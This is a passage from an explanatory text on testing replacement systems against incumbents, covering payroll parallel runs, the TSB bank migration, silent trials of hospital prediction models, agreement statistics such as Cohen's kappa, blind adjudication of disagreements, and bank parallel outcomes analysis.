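A parallel run can miss errors that both systems share. The new system usually starts with records copied from the old one, so if an employee's grade is wrong in those records, both systems will calculate the same wrong pay. Testers can catch such errors by calculating some payslips by hand from the original documents. The sample should cover as many rules as possible and include payslips on which the systems agree.

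### TSB: customers who could not log in

In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its five million customers and their 1.3 billion records from a platform belonging to Lloyds Banking Group to one built for its new owner, the Spanish bank Sabadell. The new platform was a version of Sabadell's Spanish system that needed substantial changes for Britain, and the Financial Conduct Authority (2022), a British regulator, described it as not yet proven. The move seemed to have succeeded at first, but then up to 1.9 million customers could not reach their accounts online or through the mobile app (Which?, *TSB to pay out £115.8m to customers hit by IT crisis*, 2018).

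TSB commissioned the law firm Slaughter and May to investigate. Tech Monitor quotes the firm's criticisms of the choice to move almost everything at once, which TSB's board had not discussed in any substance. The firm also judged the testing insufficient for a platform made up largely of new software. TSB told a parliamentary committee that the migration was "phased". There may have been earlier stages, but according to the regulator, most of the move took place over the weekend of 20 to 22 April. Moving this way leaves no period in which both platforms carry the full workload.

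Sabis, the Sabadell subsidiary that built the platform, also tested only one of the platform's two data centres. It had recommended this to avoid interrupting the bank's cash machines, according to FStech's *TSB publishes damning IT migration review*. Problems with the configuration of the two data centres contributed to the failure. Paul Pester, TSB's chief executive at the time, said that the board had not known of the decision and would have refused to switch if it had, according to the BBC's *TSB lacked common sense before IT meltdown, says report*. His statement bears on his own responsibility, so it is weak evidence of what the board would have done.

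Reconciling every balance would probably not have prevented this. Comparing balances shows whether the records arrived intact and whether the new ledger handles payments, interest and fees correctly, but it does not test the servers that let customers log in. TSB's engineers could have tested those by mirroring customers' live requests to the new platform at full volume, through both data centres. Even then, they would not have seen how people behave during a failure. Computer Weekly reports that fraud attacks on TSB's customers rose to 70 times the normal level at the peak.

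### The cost of running both

During a parallel run, an organisation pays for two systems and for people to investigate the differences, and it waits longer for the savings it expects from the new one. Canada expected Phoenix to save C$70 million a year, so each month of delay would have cost nearly C$6 million in expected savings. In Queensland, a member of the project board put the cost of delay at about A$1 million a month.

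These sums are small compared with the cost of the failed system, which the Queensland Government's *Health Payroll Commission of Inquiry announced* put at A$1.25 billion or more. Ross (2013), in *Evidence of Testing*, quotes the inquiry's figure of about A$1.2 billion over eight years. Much of that money would surely have gone on running a complicated payroll whatever the tests had found. Suppose that only a tenth of it, A$120 million, was avoidable, and that a six-month parallel run would have cost A$12 million, twice the board member's figure for delay. The run would then have paid for itself if it had lowered the chance of such a failure by ten percentage points. Given what the existing tests had already shown, a reduction of that size seems easy to achieve.

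The best argument for a single cutover is that the old system may not last. Queensland's board feared that LATTICE would break down and leave 78,000 people without pay, and a parallel run would have prolonged its dependence on LATTICE. Chesterman accepted that the risk might have been high but found that the board had focused on it to the exclusion of everything else, including warnings from its own testers. Janette Jones, who managed the payroll, told the inquiry that LATTICE might have lasted another six months. She also thought that abandoning the launch would mean two more years of work, so a short extension may not have been possible.

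IBM's old warnings are also reasons to limit a parallel run, since double entry still adds errors and the two procedures may differ too much to compare. Queensland's new system, for example, would not pay anyone without a valid roster, so some differences from the old system's results would have been intended. An employer can keep the cost down by feeding both systems from one set of entries and comparing individual pays for a few departments, chosen for their awkward cases. The comparison has to come after the last significant change to the candidate, with enough time left to postpone the launch if the results are bad.

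## Checking a model on live inputs: silent trials in hospitals

Unlike a payroll team, which can compare two figures for the same payslip, a hospital testing a predictive model seldom has a second figure, because doctors do not usually write down a probability for each patient. In a silent trial, researchers instead compare the model's scores with what later happens to the patients. They hide the scores from clinicians until the outcomes are known, because a doctor who saw a high score might treat the patient differently and so change the outcome used to check the model.

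Most silent trials report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the model gave a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who turned out to have the condition than to a randomly chosen patient who did not, counting a tie as half. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a hospital that wants to act on them must also choose a threshold above which the model flags a patient. At that threshold, *sensitivity* is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags, and *specificity* is the share of patients without it whom the model does not flag.

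### Kidney scans in Toronto

A trial at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto found a very large gap between a model's performance on stored data and on live patients. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes the model, designed for infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney that occurs when urine does not drain properly. The condition clears up by itself in many infants, but doctors repeat the ultrasound every three to six months, typically for several years. Some children also have tests that involve catheters and radioactive tracers. The team wanted to predict from one ultrasound which children would eventually need surgery, so that the others could avoid some of the tests.

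The researchers trained the model on 1,643 kidneys from 294 children and tested it on a random fifth they had held back. They then ran the silent trial from August to December 2020. The clinicians worked as usual while a separate research team fed the model the images from each visit and later recorded whether the child had surgery. The trial included 523 kidneys from 150 children, counting each repeat ultrasound of a kidney separately.

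| Model and test data | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, held-out scans | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| Original model, first silent trial | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| Age and side of the body added, first silent trial | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
| Image files corrected, first silent trial | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
| Retrained model, second silent trial | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |

In the first silent trial the model flagged every kidney. Anyone who had monitored only its sensitivity would have concluded that it had improved.

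The team compared the two sets of patients. Children in the silent trial were younger (35 weeks on average, against 61), and a larger share of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side (42% against 36%), but giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney barely helped. The main cause was that the training images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Applying the same cropping and brightness adjustments to the new images did not remove the difference, but then saving them as JPEG files and reloading them raised the AUROC to 0.85. JPEG compression discards fine detail and PNG compression does not, so the model had probably come to depend on traces of JPEG compression, although Kwong and colleagues did not establish the mechanism. Replaying the archive could not have exposed the fault, because the archive contained only JPEG files.

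The 0.85 is somewhat inflated, because the researchers had tried several repairs on those same 523 kidneys. They therefore retrained the model on both sets of images and tested it on 711 kidneys from a second silent trial, where its AUROC was 0.91. This matched the original AUROC, but specificity was still below its original level. At the chosen threshold, the model would have flagged about 73 of the 75 kidneys that led to surgery and about 290 of the 636 that did not, so only about one flag in five would have been correct.

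The team also compared results by sex, side, ultrasound machine and postal code, and found a sensitivity above 90% in every group. Some groups were tiny, and the 100% sensitivity for girls came from six scans.

### Faults that live inputs expose

Silent trials are also good at finding fields that are missing at the moment of prediction. *DEPLOYR* (Corbin, Maclay and colleagues, 2023) describes a five-week silent trial of 12 models at Stanford. Each model ran when a clinician signed an order for a blood test, and predicted whether one component, such as sodium, would come back abnormal. The team had trained the models on a research copy of the hospital's records, but the live models read the record system itself. All 12 had a lower AUROC on live data than on stored data, by between 0.01 and 0.08. These results clearly point to a drop, though they are weaker evidence than 12 separate trials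 would be because the models shared a data source and many patients.

Corbin and colleagues suggest three causes but do not measure how much each contributed: changes in the data over time, imperfect matching of fields between the two sources, and fields that seemed to be available in the research copy but that the live system could not supply. The last is a common problem with replay, because a stored record can include entries that staff made after the doctor placed the order. The cloud computing for the trial cost less than $300, though the staff who connected such a system to the hospital's records would have cost far more.

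The mix of patients can also shift. *An artificial intelligence system for predicting the deterioration of COVID-19 patients* describes a silent run of a model that read chest X-rays. In the run's 375 examinations, from May and June 2020, 10.1% of patients deteriorated within 96 hours, against 20.3% in the stored test data. If such a model flagged 80% of the patients who would deteriorate and 20% of the others, about half of its flags would be right at the old rate but only 31% at the new one, even though the model had not changed. Doctors would get roughly twice as many false alarms for each correct one and might start to ignore the alarms.

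A live run also shows whether scores arrive in time. The COVID-19 system took about two seconds to fetch an image and score it, but a model's score can still come too late if it depends on a laboratory result that takes hours to reach the record. Delays and broken connections are often easy to repair once found. *From compute to care*, an account of an early-warning system for hospital patients, reports that silent testing and a phased launch exposed unexpected faults in the models and data connections, which led to numerous updates before launch.

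It is hard to decide how large a fall in performance is acceptable. Rigny, Biggart and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, tested a model at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London that predicts whether a child will have a short stay (up to three days) or a long one. Its accuracy was 88% on test data and 77.6% over a six-month silent run of 1,052 admissions. The share of wrong predictions therefore rose from 12% to 22%, although they describe the results as consistent. A manager who planned beds around the test result would have made almost twice as many mistakes as expected. Whether that matters depends on how the hospital uses the model, so it should set its limit before the trial begins.

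### Checking the scores against the patients

All of these figures depend on knowing the right answer for each patient. At Stanford it came from laboratory tests. In Toronto the researchers counted a kidney as obstructed if the child had surgery, a decision that Kwong and colleagues acknowledge varies with the surgeon's judgement and the family's wishes. The 0.91 therefore measures how well the model predicted which children would have surgery, which may differ from how well it identified those who needed it.

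Many silent trials do less checking than this. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, by Lana Tikhomirov of Adelaide University and her colleagues, covers 75 of the 891 articles they found from 2015 to 2025. The trials overwhelmingly reported technical scores such as AUROC. Far fewer checked the model's outputs against what someone at the hospital established was actually wrong with the patients, and those that did varied widely in thoroughness. The articles also contained relatively little discussion of how staff would use the models.

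Checking a model takes more work when the disease is rare. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (2026), Bramley, Sharman and colleagues ran a commercial system in shadow mode on 13,802 chest X-rays in Greater Manchester. The system can detect 124 findings, and the hospitals needed to choose which ones should move an X-ray up the queue for a radiologist. To estimate sensitivity, the researchers used a separate group of 1,282 patients with confirmed lung cancer.

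| Findings that trigger priority | X-rays moved up the queue | Cancers caught |
|---|---|---|
| 18 findings much commoner in the cancer group | 11% | 91% |
| 32 findings chosen by clinicians | 22% | 96% |
| All 41 findings in the high-priority group | 38% | 97% |

The middle column comes from the shadow run and doesn't depend on knowing who had cancer, so it is a sound guide to the extra work. The estimates of safety are much weaker. The researchers assumed that 1% of the 13,802 patients had a detectable cancer, because checking would have taken too much work. With the clinicians' choice of findings, they estimated that 99.95% of the patients the system left in the ordinary queue had no cancer. But under the same assumption, a system that flagged nobody would score 99% on this measure. The cancer group also included only patients whose original X-ray report had noted an abnormality, so the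 study did not test the system on cancers that radiologists had missed.

Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reported that no formal guidelines for silent trials existed when the review appeared. An international group called CANAIRI (Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials) is writing some. According to *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025), the group wants hospitals to go well beyond measuring accuracy and also use silent trials to choose thresholds for risk categories, check data security, test how the system fits into daily work, and look for unfair results among their own patients. It also wants hospitals to consult patients. The Toronto team had already tried this with a short questionnaire, in which 68% of 44 families supported the use of AI in their care.

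Melissa McCradden, who leads CANAIRI and worked on the Toronto study, wants silent trials to become mandatory. Such a requirement would probably have stopped the first version of the kidney model, since a few dozen live scans would have shown that it flagged everything. But a mandatory trial that required only an AUROC would add little to the trials that Tikhomirov and her colleagues criticise. A silent run also cannot test some of CANAIRI's aims. Engineers can confirm that a score would reach the right screen, but they cannot measure how much clinicians would rely on it, because clinicians never see it during the trial.

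### From a silent score to a live result

Even a well-checked silent trial measures predictions, while a hospital adopts a model to change what happens to patients. *AI as an intervention* makes this distinction. It recommends silent trials for studying how a model behaves under live conditions, and prospective trials, ideally randomised, for measuring outcomes. A simple formula shows what lies between them:

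bad outcomes prevented = N × p × r × e

N is the number of patients the model flags, and p is the share of them who would have a bad outcome if nobody acted. Staff reach a share r of these patients, and the action works for a share e of those they reach. A silent trial can estimate N and p, but not r or e, because nobody acts on the scores.

*From prediction to practice* (McMahon, Kluckert and colleagues, 2026) follows one model through all these stages at the University Hospital of Zurich. The model predicted which patients would miss an MRI appointment or cancel with less than two days' notice. Its AUROC was 0.65 on held-out appointments and 0.61 on 5,882 more appointments in a 13-month silent test. The researchers attribute part of the fall to changes in the appointments. For example, prostate scans became more common, and fewer records lacked a reason for the appointment. A missing reason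 had been one of the model's most useful predictors. The silent test also let the team rehearse the whole process, from extracting the data to sending predictions to staff.

A staff member then phoned patients flagged by the model for nine months in 2023 to remind them of their appointments. The calls made no measurable difference to attendance. Of the 274 patients in this group, 21.9% missed their appointment, compared with 22.0% of the 460 flagged patients in the control group. The model still ranked patients sensibly. In the control group, 28% of patients in the riskiest quarter missed their appointment, compared with 19% in the least risky quarter.

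The caller reached only 158 of the 274 patients, or 58%. Of those reached, 18.4% missed the appointment, against 26.7% of those who did not pick up. This difference may not be due to the calls, because people who answer the telephone may also be more likely to keep appointments, as McMahon and colleagues point out. The fair comparison, between everyone the hospital tried to call and the control group, shows no effect.

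The trial could have missed a modest benefit. If calls had persuaded half of the would-be absentees they reached, they would have prevented about 17 missed appointments (274 × 0.22 × 0.58 × 0.5), and the rate would have fallen from 22% to about 16%. That drop is about the same size as the margin of error, which a rough calculation from the group sizes puts at six percentage points either way. The control group was also only partly random, because the hospital assigned flagged patients at random on days when it made calls but put all of them in the control group on other days.

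A larger study, *Guiding Clostridioides difficile Infection Prevention Efforts in a Hospital Setting With AI*, examined a model that predicts which inpatients will catch a serious bowel infection, so that staff can take extra precautions with them. It compared about 39,000 patients before the hospital introduced the model with about 40,500 afterwards. Infections, the main outcome, did not fall significantly, but use of antimicrobial drugs associated with the infection fell substantially. Because this was a before-and-after comparison, other changes at the hospital over the same period could have affected the results.

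Such follow-ups are uncommon. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, found only 18 studies of medical AI after development that met their criteria, and few of those monitored a system in live use. HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports an analysis in which only three of 1,357 AI devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness. Hospitals could collect this evidence as part of the launch. Stanford's software, for instance, can show clinicians a score or hide it at random, which would let the hospital compare patients whose doctors saw the score with those whose doctors did not.

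## Why agreement with the incumbent misleads

Hospitals can often check a model against what later happened to the patients. Many other organisations compare the candidate only with the incumbent, because they can do that on the first day and it costs almost nothing. At the refund desk, the agreement rate was 89%. But the staff approve 80% of requests, so a program that approved every request would agree with them 80% of the time.

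### Correcting for chance

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, allows for this. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected from two deciders who approve at the same rates as the real ones but whose decisions are unrelated:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The program approves 85% of requests and the staff approve 80%, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.85 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.71. With an observed agreement of 0.89, kappa is (0.89 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71), or 0.62. A program that approved everything would have a kappa of zero, because its observed and expected agreement would both be 0.80.

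A popular scale labels kappa values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", but the two statisticians who proposed it in 1977 based it on personal opinion. Kappa also depends on the mix of cases. Suppose the program and the staff agree on 89% of requests, and their disagreements split evenly in both directions. Kappa is 0.78 if the staff approve half of the requests and 0.39 if they approve 90%. A shop's kappa could therefore fall after Christmas because the mix of requests changed, with no change in the program.

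*Assessing ChatGPT-4 as a clinical decision support tool in neuro-oncology radiotherapy* shows the same effect. It compared ChatGPT-4's recommendations for 101 patients with those of a hospital's tumour board (a panel of specialists) and those of an independent specialist. ChatGPT-4 agreed with the independent specialist more often than with the board (79% against 76%), but its kappa was lower with the specialist (0.583 against 0.606).

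Like the agreement rate, kappa does not depend on who was right. In the radiotherapy study, every patient received the treatment the board chose, so the study cannot show whether ChatGPT-4's choice would have been better in the 24% of cases where it differed.

### What agreement implies about errors

If the shop knows how often its staff are wrong, it can still use the agreement rate to put limits on the program's error rate. Suppose each request has one right answer. Let e be the share of requests the staff get wrong, d the share on which the program and the staff disagree, and a the share on which they disagree and the program is right.

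With only two possible decisions, exactly one side is right in each disagreement. The program's errors therefore come from two places. It shares the staff's mistake on e − a of the requests, and it is wrong where the staff are right on d − a. Adding these gives

candidate's error rate = e + d − 2a

The share a cannot be less than zero or more than the smaller of e and d, so the candidate's error rate lies between |e − d| and e + d. If the staff are wrong on 6% of requests and the candidate disagrees with them on 11%, its error rate is between 5%, slightly better than the staff's, and 17%, nearly three times as high.

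| Staff error rate | Disagreement rate | Candidate's error rate | Could the candidate beat the staff? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 11% | 5% to 17% | Only if it corrects more than 550 of their 600 errors |
| 6% | 1% | 5% to 7% | Yes, by one percentage point at most |
| 2% | 11% | 9% to 13% | No |
| 20% | 11% | 9% to 31% | Yes, by a wide margin |

The candidate makes fewer errors than the staff only if it is right in more than half of the disagreements. This is impossible if the disagreement rate is at least twice the staff's error rate, because the staff have not made enough mistakes for it to correct. Comparing the two rates can therefore rule out a candidate before anyone reviews individual cases. The limits also hold when there are more than two possible decisions, for example when a partial refund is an option, but then the staff and the candidate can both be wrong in the same disagreement.

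### Rewarding imitation

Suppose the shop tests two other programs on the same 10,000 requests, of which the staff get 600 wrong. Program A makes the same decisions as the staff, including the 600 mistakes. Program B corrects 500 of those mistakes and makes no new ones. Program A has a 100% agreement rate and a 6% error rate, while Program B has a 95% agreement rate and a 1% error rate. If the shop chose the program with the higher agreement rate, it would choose Program A.

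Scoring a program by its agreement with the incumbent rewards it for copying the incumbent's mistakes and penalizes it for correcting them. Copying is a realistic risk because developers often train the program on the staff's past decisions. The program learns the staff's habits, then gets credit for them when a trial compares it with the same staff.

Mairittha, Phorncharoenmusikul and Worapradidth (2025), in *AI Autonomy Coefficient (α)*, propose a deployment test with this weakness. They argue that companies selling "AI" products in which hidden workers do most of the work exploit those workers and mislead customers and investors. Their coefficient is the share of decisions that the software makes without human intervention, and they consider a product that scores below 0.5 to be disguised human labour.

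Before launch, the software must reach a target coefficient, with 0.8 suggested, in each of two stages. In the offline stage, the coefficient is the share of stored test cases on which the software's confidence exceeds a set level. In the shadow stage, a person decides each live case without seeing the software's answer, and the procedure labels every disagreement "Human-Required". The coefficient is then the share of cases without that label, which is the agreement rate. If the software misses the target at either stage, the developers must rework it and start again.

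The refund program would pass the shadow stage with a score of 0.89. A program that approved everything would also pass, because its score of 0.80 equals the target and the test blocks only scores below the target. That program would pass the offline stage too if it always reported high confidence, since that stage does not check the answers. Program B would also pass, but the procedure would label each of its 500 corrections as work that needs a human.

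Mairittha and colleagues applied the test in one case study. An existing product scored 0.38, and human time accounted for more than 90% of its decision-making cost. Its replacement scored 0.45 at first and 0.85 after three rounds of rework. Mairittha and colleagues acknowledge that one case is little evidence and that fields such as medicine and aviation may need a different threshold. They do not report who was right in the disagreements, so some of the improvement could have come from learning the workers' mistakes.

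The coefficient works for its original purpose, testing a company's claim that its software does the job alone. If workers would have decided 55% of cases differently, the company can hardly make that claim. But a launch test should check whether the software decides well, and a high score is poor evidence of that.

*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for recording how people and AI agents share work, recommends broader evidence before an agent gets more freedom. This includes how often people override or reject the agent's work, how often it abstains or escalates, policy violations, delays, costs and incidents. A person must still sign off. But overrides and rejections are also forms of disagreement, and they can occur only if someone looks at the agent's work. In the protocol's example policy, software only records the agent's output in shadow mode, and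 full review begins at the next stage.

### When agreement is a fair test

Agreement is a good test when the incumbent is almost always right, because the candidate's error rate is then close to the disagreement rate. GitHub's old merge code met this standard, and so did payslips that staff had checked against contracts. The raw output of Queensland's old payroll did not, because it needed many manual corrections.

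Agreement with the old system is also a suitable test when a company is only moving a working program to new computers. The company usually wants the same output as before, oddities included, because other programs and people depend on it. A different answer is then a defect, even if it is a better one, and the company can decide separately whether to change the rule.

In other trials, a sudden change in agreement is still a useful warning. If the refund program's agreement with the staff falls from 89% to 75% in a week, something has changed. For example, the copied requests may be missing a field, or a new staff member may have started. An engineer should find the cause before continuing the trial.

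### Finding out who was right

If outcomes eventually become known, the organization can score both the incumbent and the new system against them. Otherwise it needs *adjudication*, in which a qualified reviewer judges which decision was right without knowing which decision came from which source.

1. Keep the decisions independent, so that the staff decide without seeing the candidate's answer.
2. Sort the cases into agreements and disagreements, draw a random sample from each group, and note what fraction of the group it represents.
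3. Remove anything that identifies the decider, put the two decisions in random order, and give reviewers the case record as it stood at the time.
4. Have two reviewers judge each case separately against a written standard, and bring in a third when they differ widely.
5. Scale the results up to the full number of cases, and weight each error by the harm it does.
6. Record the verdict and the reason for each case.

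*AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a review of AI support for remote consultations, reports that in 102,059 virtual visits, clinicians chose the AI's top diagnosis 60.9% of the time and a diagnosis somewhere on its list 84.2% of the time. The clinicians could see the list when they chose, so the review treats these figures as measures of agreement, not accuracy.

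Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, studied 461 visits to a virtual urgent care clinic run by Cedars-Sinai, a hospital group in Los Angeles. They counted an agreement only when the AI and the physician matched on the diagnosis group, prescriptions, laboratory tests and referrals, which happened in 262 visits (56.8%). Experienced physicians then reviewed all 199 disagreements and a random 85 of the agreements, rating each set of recommendations as optimal, reasonable, inadequate or potentially harmful. The researchers gave each reviewed agreement a weight of about three to account for the agreements that were not reviewed.

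The reviewers rated the AI's recommendations higher in 20.8% of visits, the physicians' higher in 11.3%, and the two equally in 67.9%. The AI and the physicians agreed in fewer visits than that, so in at least a tenth of all visits they disagreed but were rated equally. The reviewers judged 2.8% of the AI's recommendations and 4.6% of the physicians' to be potentially harmful, a difference within the margin of error. An agreement test with a target of 0.8 would have blocked this system.

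The evidence that the AI did better is weaker than the design suggests. Reviewers knew which recommendations came from the AI, and K Health, which developed the AI, paid for the study and had employees involved in the adjudication. The physicians may also have looked at the AI's suggestions, which they could see by scrolling down. The study left out 133 visits in which the AI's confidence was too low for full recommendations, so the result applies only to visits where it made them.

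### Adjudicating the refund desk

Suppose the shop's reviewers examine a quarter of the disagreements and one in twenty of the agreements. (The figures are again invented.)

| Group | Requests | Reviewed | Reviewers' verdict | Staff errors (estimate) | Candidate errors (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the candidate approves | 800 | 200 | Candidate right in 80 | 320 | 480 |
| Only the staff approve | 300 | 75 | Candidate right in 40 | 160 | 140 |
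| Both decide alike | 8,900 | 445 | Both wrong in 6 | 120 | 120 |
| Total | 10,000 | 720 | | 600 | 740 |

The program is wrong on 7.4% of requests and the staff on 6%, but wrong payments and wrong refusals do not cost the same. If a wrongly paid refund costs the shop £40 and a wrongly refused one costs £100 in lost custom, then on the requests where the two disagree, the program's errors cost £33,200 (480 × £40 + 140 × £100) and the staff's cost £38,400 (320 × £100 + 160 × £40). The program makes more mistakes but loses the shop less money, and this holds as long as a wrong refusal costs more than about 1.8 times as much as a wrong payment. Managers should estimate that ratio before they see the results, because afterwards they could pick one that favours the decision they want.

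The 120 shared errors cancel out of this comparison, since the shop would make them with either decider. The shop still has to look for them, because they count towards the total error rate and may include a type of fraud that both miss. The estimate is rough because it rests on six cases. The number of cases a trial needs depends largely on such rare errors.

Developers of medical tests use the term "discrepant resolution" for rechecking only the disagreements and assuming that the agreements are right. Here it would put the staff's error rate at 4.8% and the program's at 6.2%, both too low. FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* gives an example of the practice and its problems. The Gray Sheet's *IVD Study Designs Warrant Consultation With CDRH Staff* reports that FDA, in its draft, called the practice inadequate on its own for judging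 a new test against an imperfect standard.

Shared errors can be common when the cases are hard. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, an AI system suggested diagnoses for 120 consultations without showing them to the physicians, much as in shadow mode. Its suggestion was wrong in 47 consultations, and in 19 of those the physician independently made the same mistake. Agreement scoring would have counted all 19, or 16% of the consultations, as successes.

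Asking another expert does not always reveal errors that the old and new systems share. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) tested five AI systems on 150 diagnostic cases. All five gave the wrong leading diagnosis in eight cases, and in seven of those every physician who answered was wrong too. Reviewers who know only what the deciders knew may repeat the error, so when they check a sample of cases where the two systems agreed, it is worth giving them later information, such as test results or what the customer said in a follow-up call.

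### How consistent experts are

The incumbent at a refund desk is usually several people, who do not always agree. In *Artificial Intelligence Increases the Agreement among Physicians Classifying Focal Skeleton/Bone Marrow Uptake*, ten physicians classified the same scans of patients with Hodgkin's lymphoma, a blood cancer. The average kappa between pairs was 0.51, and individual pairs ranged from 0.25 to 0.80. A candidate system's agreement with the incumbent would have depended heavily on which physician it was compared with.

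When the physicians saw an AI system's advice, their average kappa, a measure of agreement, rose to 0.61. They agreed more, but they may have been making the same mistakes. Reviewers may also converge on a candidate system's answer, which is another reason to hide its source from them.

An organisation can measure its own consistency by having a second member of staff decide a sample of cases without seeing the first decision. The rate at which the two agree is a fairer benchmark for the program than 100%. In the radiotherapy study, the independent specialist agreed with the tumour board in 90% of cases, 14 points above ChatGPT-4's 76%. At the refund desk, two members of staff who each got 6% of requests wrong, and whose mistakes were unrelated, would disagree on 2 × 0.06 × 0.94, or about 11%, of requests. The program disagrees with the staff just as often, so this measure alone can't distinguish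 it from another member of staff.

### Treating consistency as evidence

If experts nearly always make the same decision on a certain kind of case, their agreement might be evidence that the decision is right. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, proposed using agreement as evidence when nobody can observe the outcome. They expected experts to be consistent only on some subsets of cases, such as defendants who are legally ineligible for bail, whom every judge would detain.

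Most organisations have only one decision per case, so they cannot measure directly how consistent their experts are. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, estimate consistency by training a model to predict the experts' decisions and selecting the cases where it gives one decision a probability of at least 95%. They then estimate how much each prediction would change if one expert's decisions counted slightly more, and drop the cases where one or a few people largely determine the prediction. If one worker takes all the night calls, for example, apparent consistency on those calls may be that worker's habit. The researchers treat the experts' decision as the right answer in the cases that remain, and use the observed outcome in all others.

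A study of 46,544 calls to a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, tested whether a model improves when it also learns from workers' consistent decisions about which calls to investigate. The county's risk model predicts whether a child will later be removed from home, but children can be at risk without needing removal. A model trained only on removals often gave low priority to calls that investigators later found to be justified, or that led to services for the family. Adding the workers' consistent decisions improved the ranking of those calls and kept about the same accuracy on removals. The researchers could check this only on calls that the workers had chosen to investigate.

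The combined method assumes that experts are correct when their decisions are consistent, which can't be checked from data on their decisions alone. In simulations based on emergency patients, a model trained only on outcomes had an AUROC of 0.795. When half of the simulated experts refused priority to every woman, the combined method still scored 0.816, because the other half's decisions kept those cases from being counted as consistent. When all of the experts refused priority to every woman, its score fell to 0.602.

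In a shadow run, consistency among staff is more useful for choosing which cases to review than for deciding who was right. If staff almost always refuse a certain kind of claim and the program approves it, reviewers should look at that disagreement early, because either the program has missed something the staff all know or the staff have all been making the same mistake.

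## Scoring the old and the new model on what happened: bank validation

The refund desk needs reviewers because the shop seldom learns whether a decision was right. A bank usually finds out, because within a year or two most borrowers have either kept up their loan payments or stopped. It can then compare the old and new models' predictions for the same loans with what the borrowers did. American bank supervisors called this *parallel outcomes analysis*.

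The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, described the method in joint guidance in April 2011. Bankers call it SR 11-7, its Federal Reserve number, and OCC (2011) published the same text as Bulletin 2011-12. The guidance shaped how US banks checked their models until April 2026, when the supervisors replaced it with a shorter text.

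### The 2011 rule

Under the 2011 guidance, a bank validated a model by examining its design, monitoring it in use, and comparing its forecasts with what happened. The supervisors called this comparison outcomes analysis.

Parallel outcomes analysis was for a model that a bank had adjusted because new data had arrived or performance had slipped. The bank tested the forecasts of both the original and the adjusted model against actual outcomes. The OCC told developers, users and reviewers that if the adjusted model did not do better, it would probably need more changes, or a complete redesign, before it replaced the original.

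This rule favours the incumbent, which is sensible because every replacement costs money and can introduce new faults. But a bank sometimes has to replace a model for another reason, such as a supplier no longer selling the data it depends on. A new model that only matches the old one may then be good enough. The supervisors wrote that further changes were "likely necessary", which allowed for such cases.

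The supervisors also set conditions for back-testing, which they defined as comparing forecasts with outcomes from a period that the developers had not used. The interval between observations had to match the period the forecast covered, so a bank that forecast defaults within twelve months should check the results after twelve months. They did not accept a holdout sample (data set aside during development) as a substitute. A holdout sample usually comes from the same years as the training data, so it cannot show whether conditions have changed since. The kidney model in Toronto had passed a holdout test before it failed on live patients.

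A bank can meet these conditions by replaying old loans or by running the adjusted model in shadow mode and waiting. Waiting gives stronger evidence, because nobody can tune a model to outcomes that have not happened yet. But if the bank makes the loans over twelve months and follows each one for twelve months, the comparison takes two years.

### Two credit models and 20,000 loans

Suppose a bank made 20,000 loans of £10,000 each. The original model estimated each loan's probability of default within a year, and the adjusted model did the same in shadow mode. In the year after taking out their loans, 800 borrowers (4%) defaulted.

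The table sorts the loans into fifths by each model's own forecast, so the same loan can be in different groups under the two models. The expected number of defaults is the sum of the forecast probabilities in the group. (The figures are invented.)

| Group of 4,000 loans | Original: expected | Original: actual | Adjusted: expected | Adjusted: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safest fifth | 44 | 40 | 20 | 30 |
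| Second | 76 | 80 | 46 | 65 |
| Third | 124 | 120 | 80 | 115 |
| Fourth | 196 | 200 | 140 | 200 |
| Riskiest fifth | 340 | 360 | 274 | 390 |
| Total | 780 | 800 | 560 | 800 |

The adjusted model ranks borrowers better. Its AUROC, the measure of ranking from the hospital trials, is 0.72, against 0.70 for the original. (Both figures count two loans in the same fifth as a tie.)

The adjusted model's *calibration*, the match between forecast probabilities and actual frequencies, is much worse. The original model forecast 780 defaults and 800 occurred, a difference that chance could easily explain. The adjusted model forecast 560, which was 240 too few. If the bank loses half of each defaulted loan, those 240 defaults would mean £1.2 million of losses that its interest rates and reserves would not have covered.

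The OCC recommended using a range of tests because some are better at checking the order of the forecasts and others at checking their absolute accuracy. The right order is enough if the bank only wants to turn away its riskiest applicants, but absolute accuracy also matters if the bank uses the forecasts to set interest rates.

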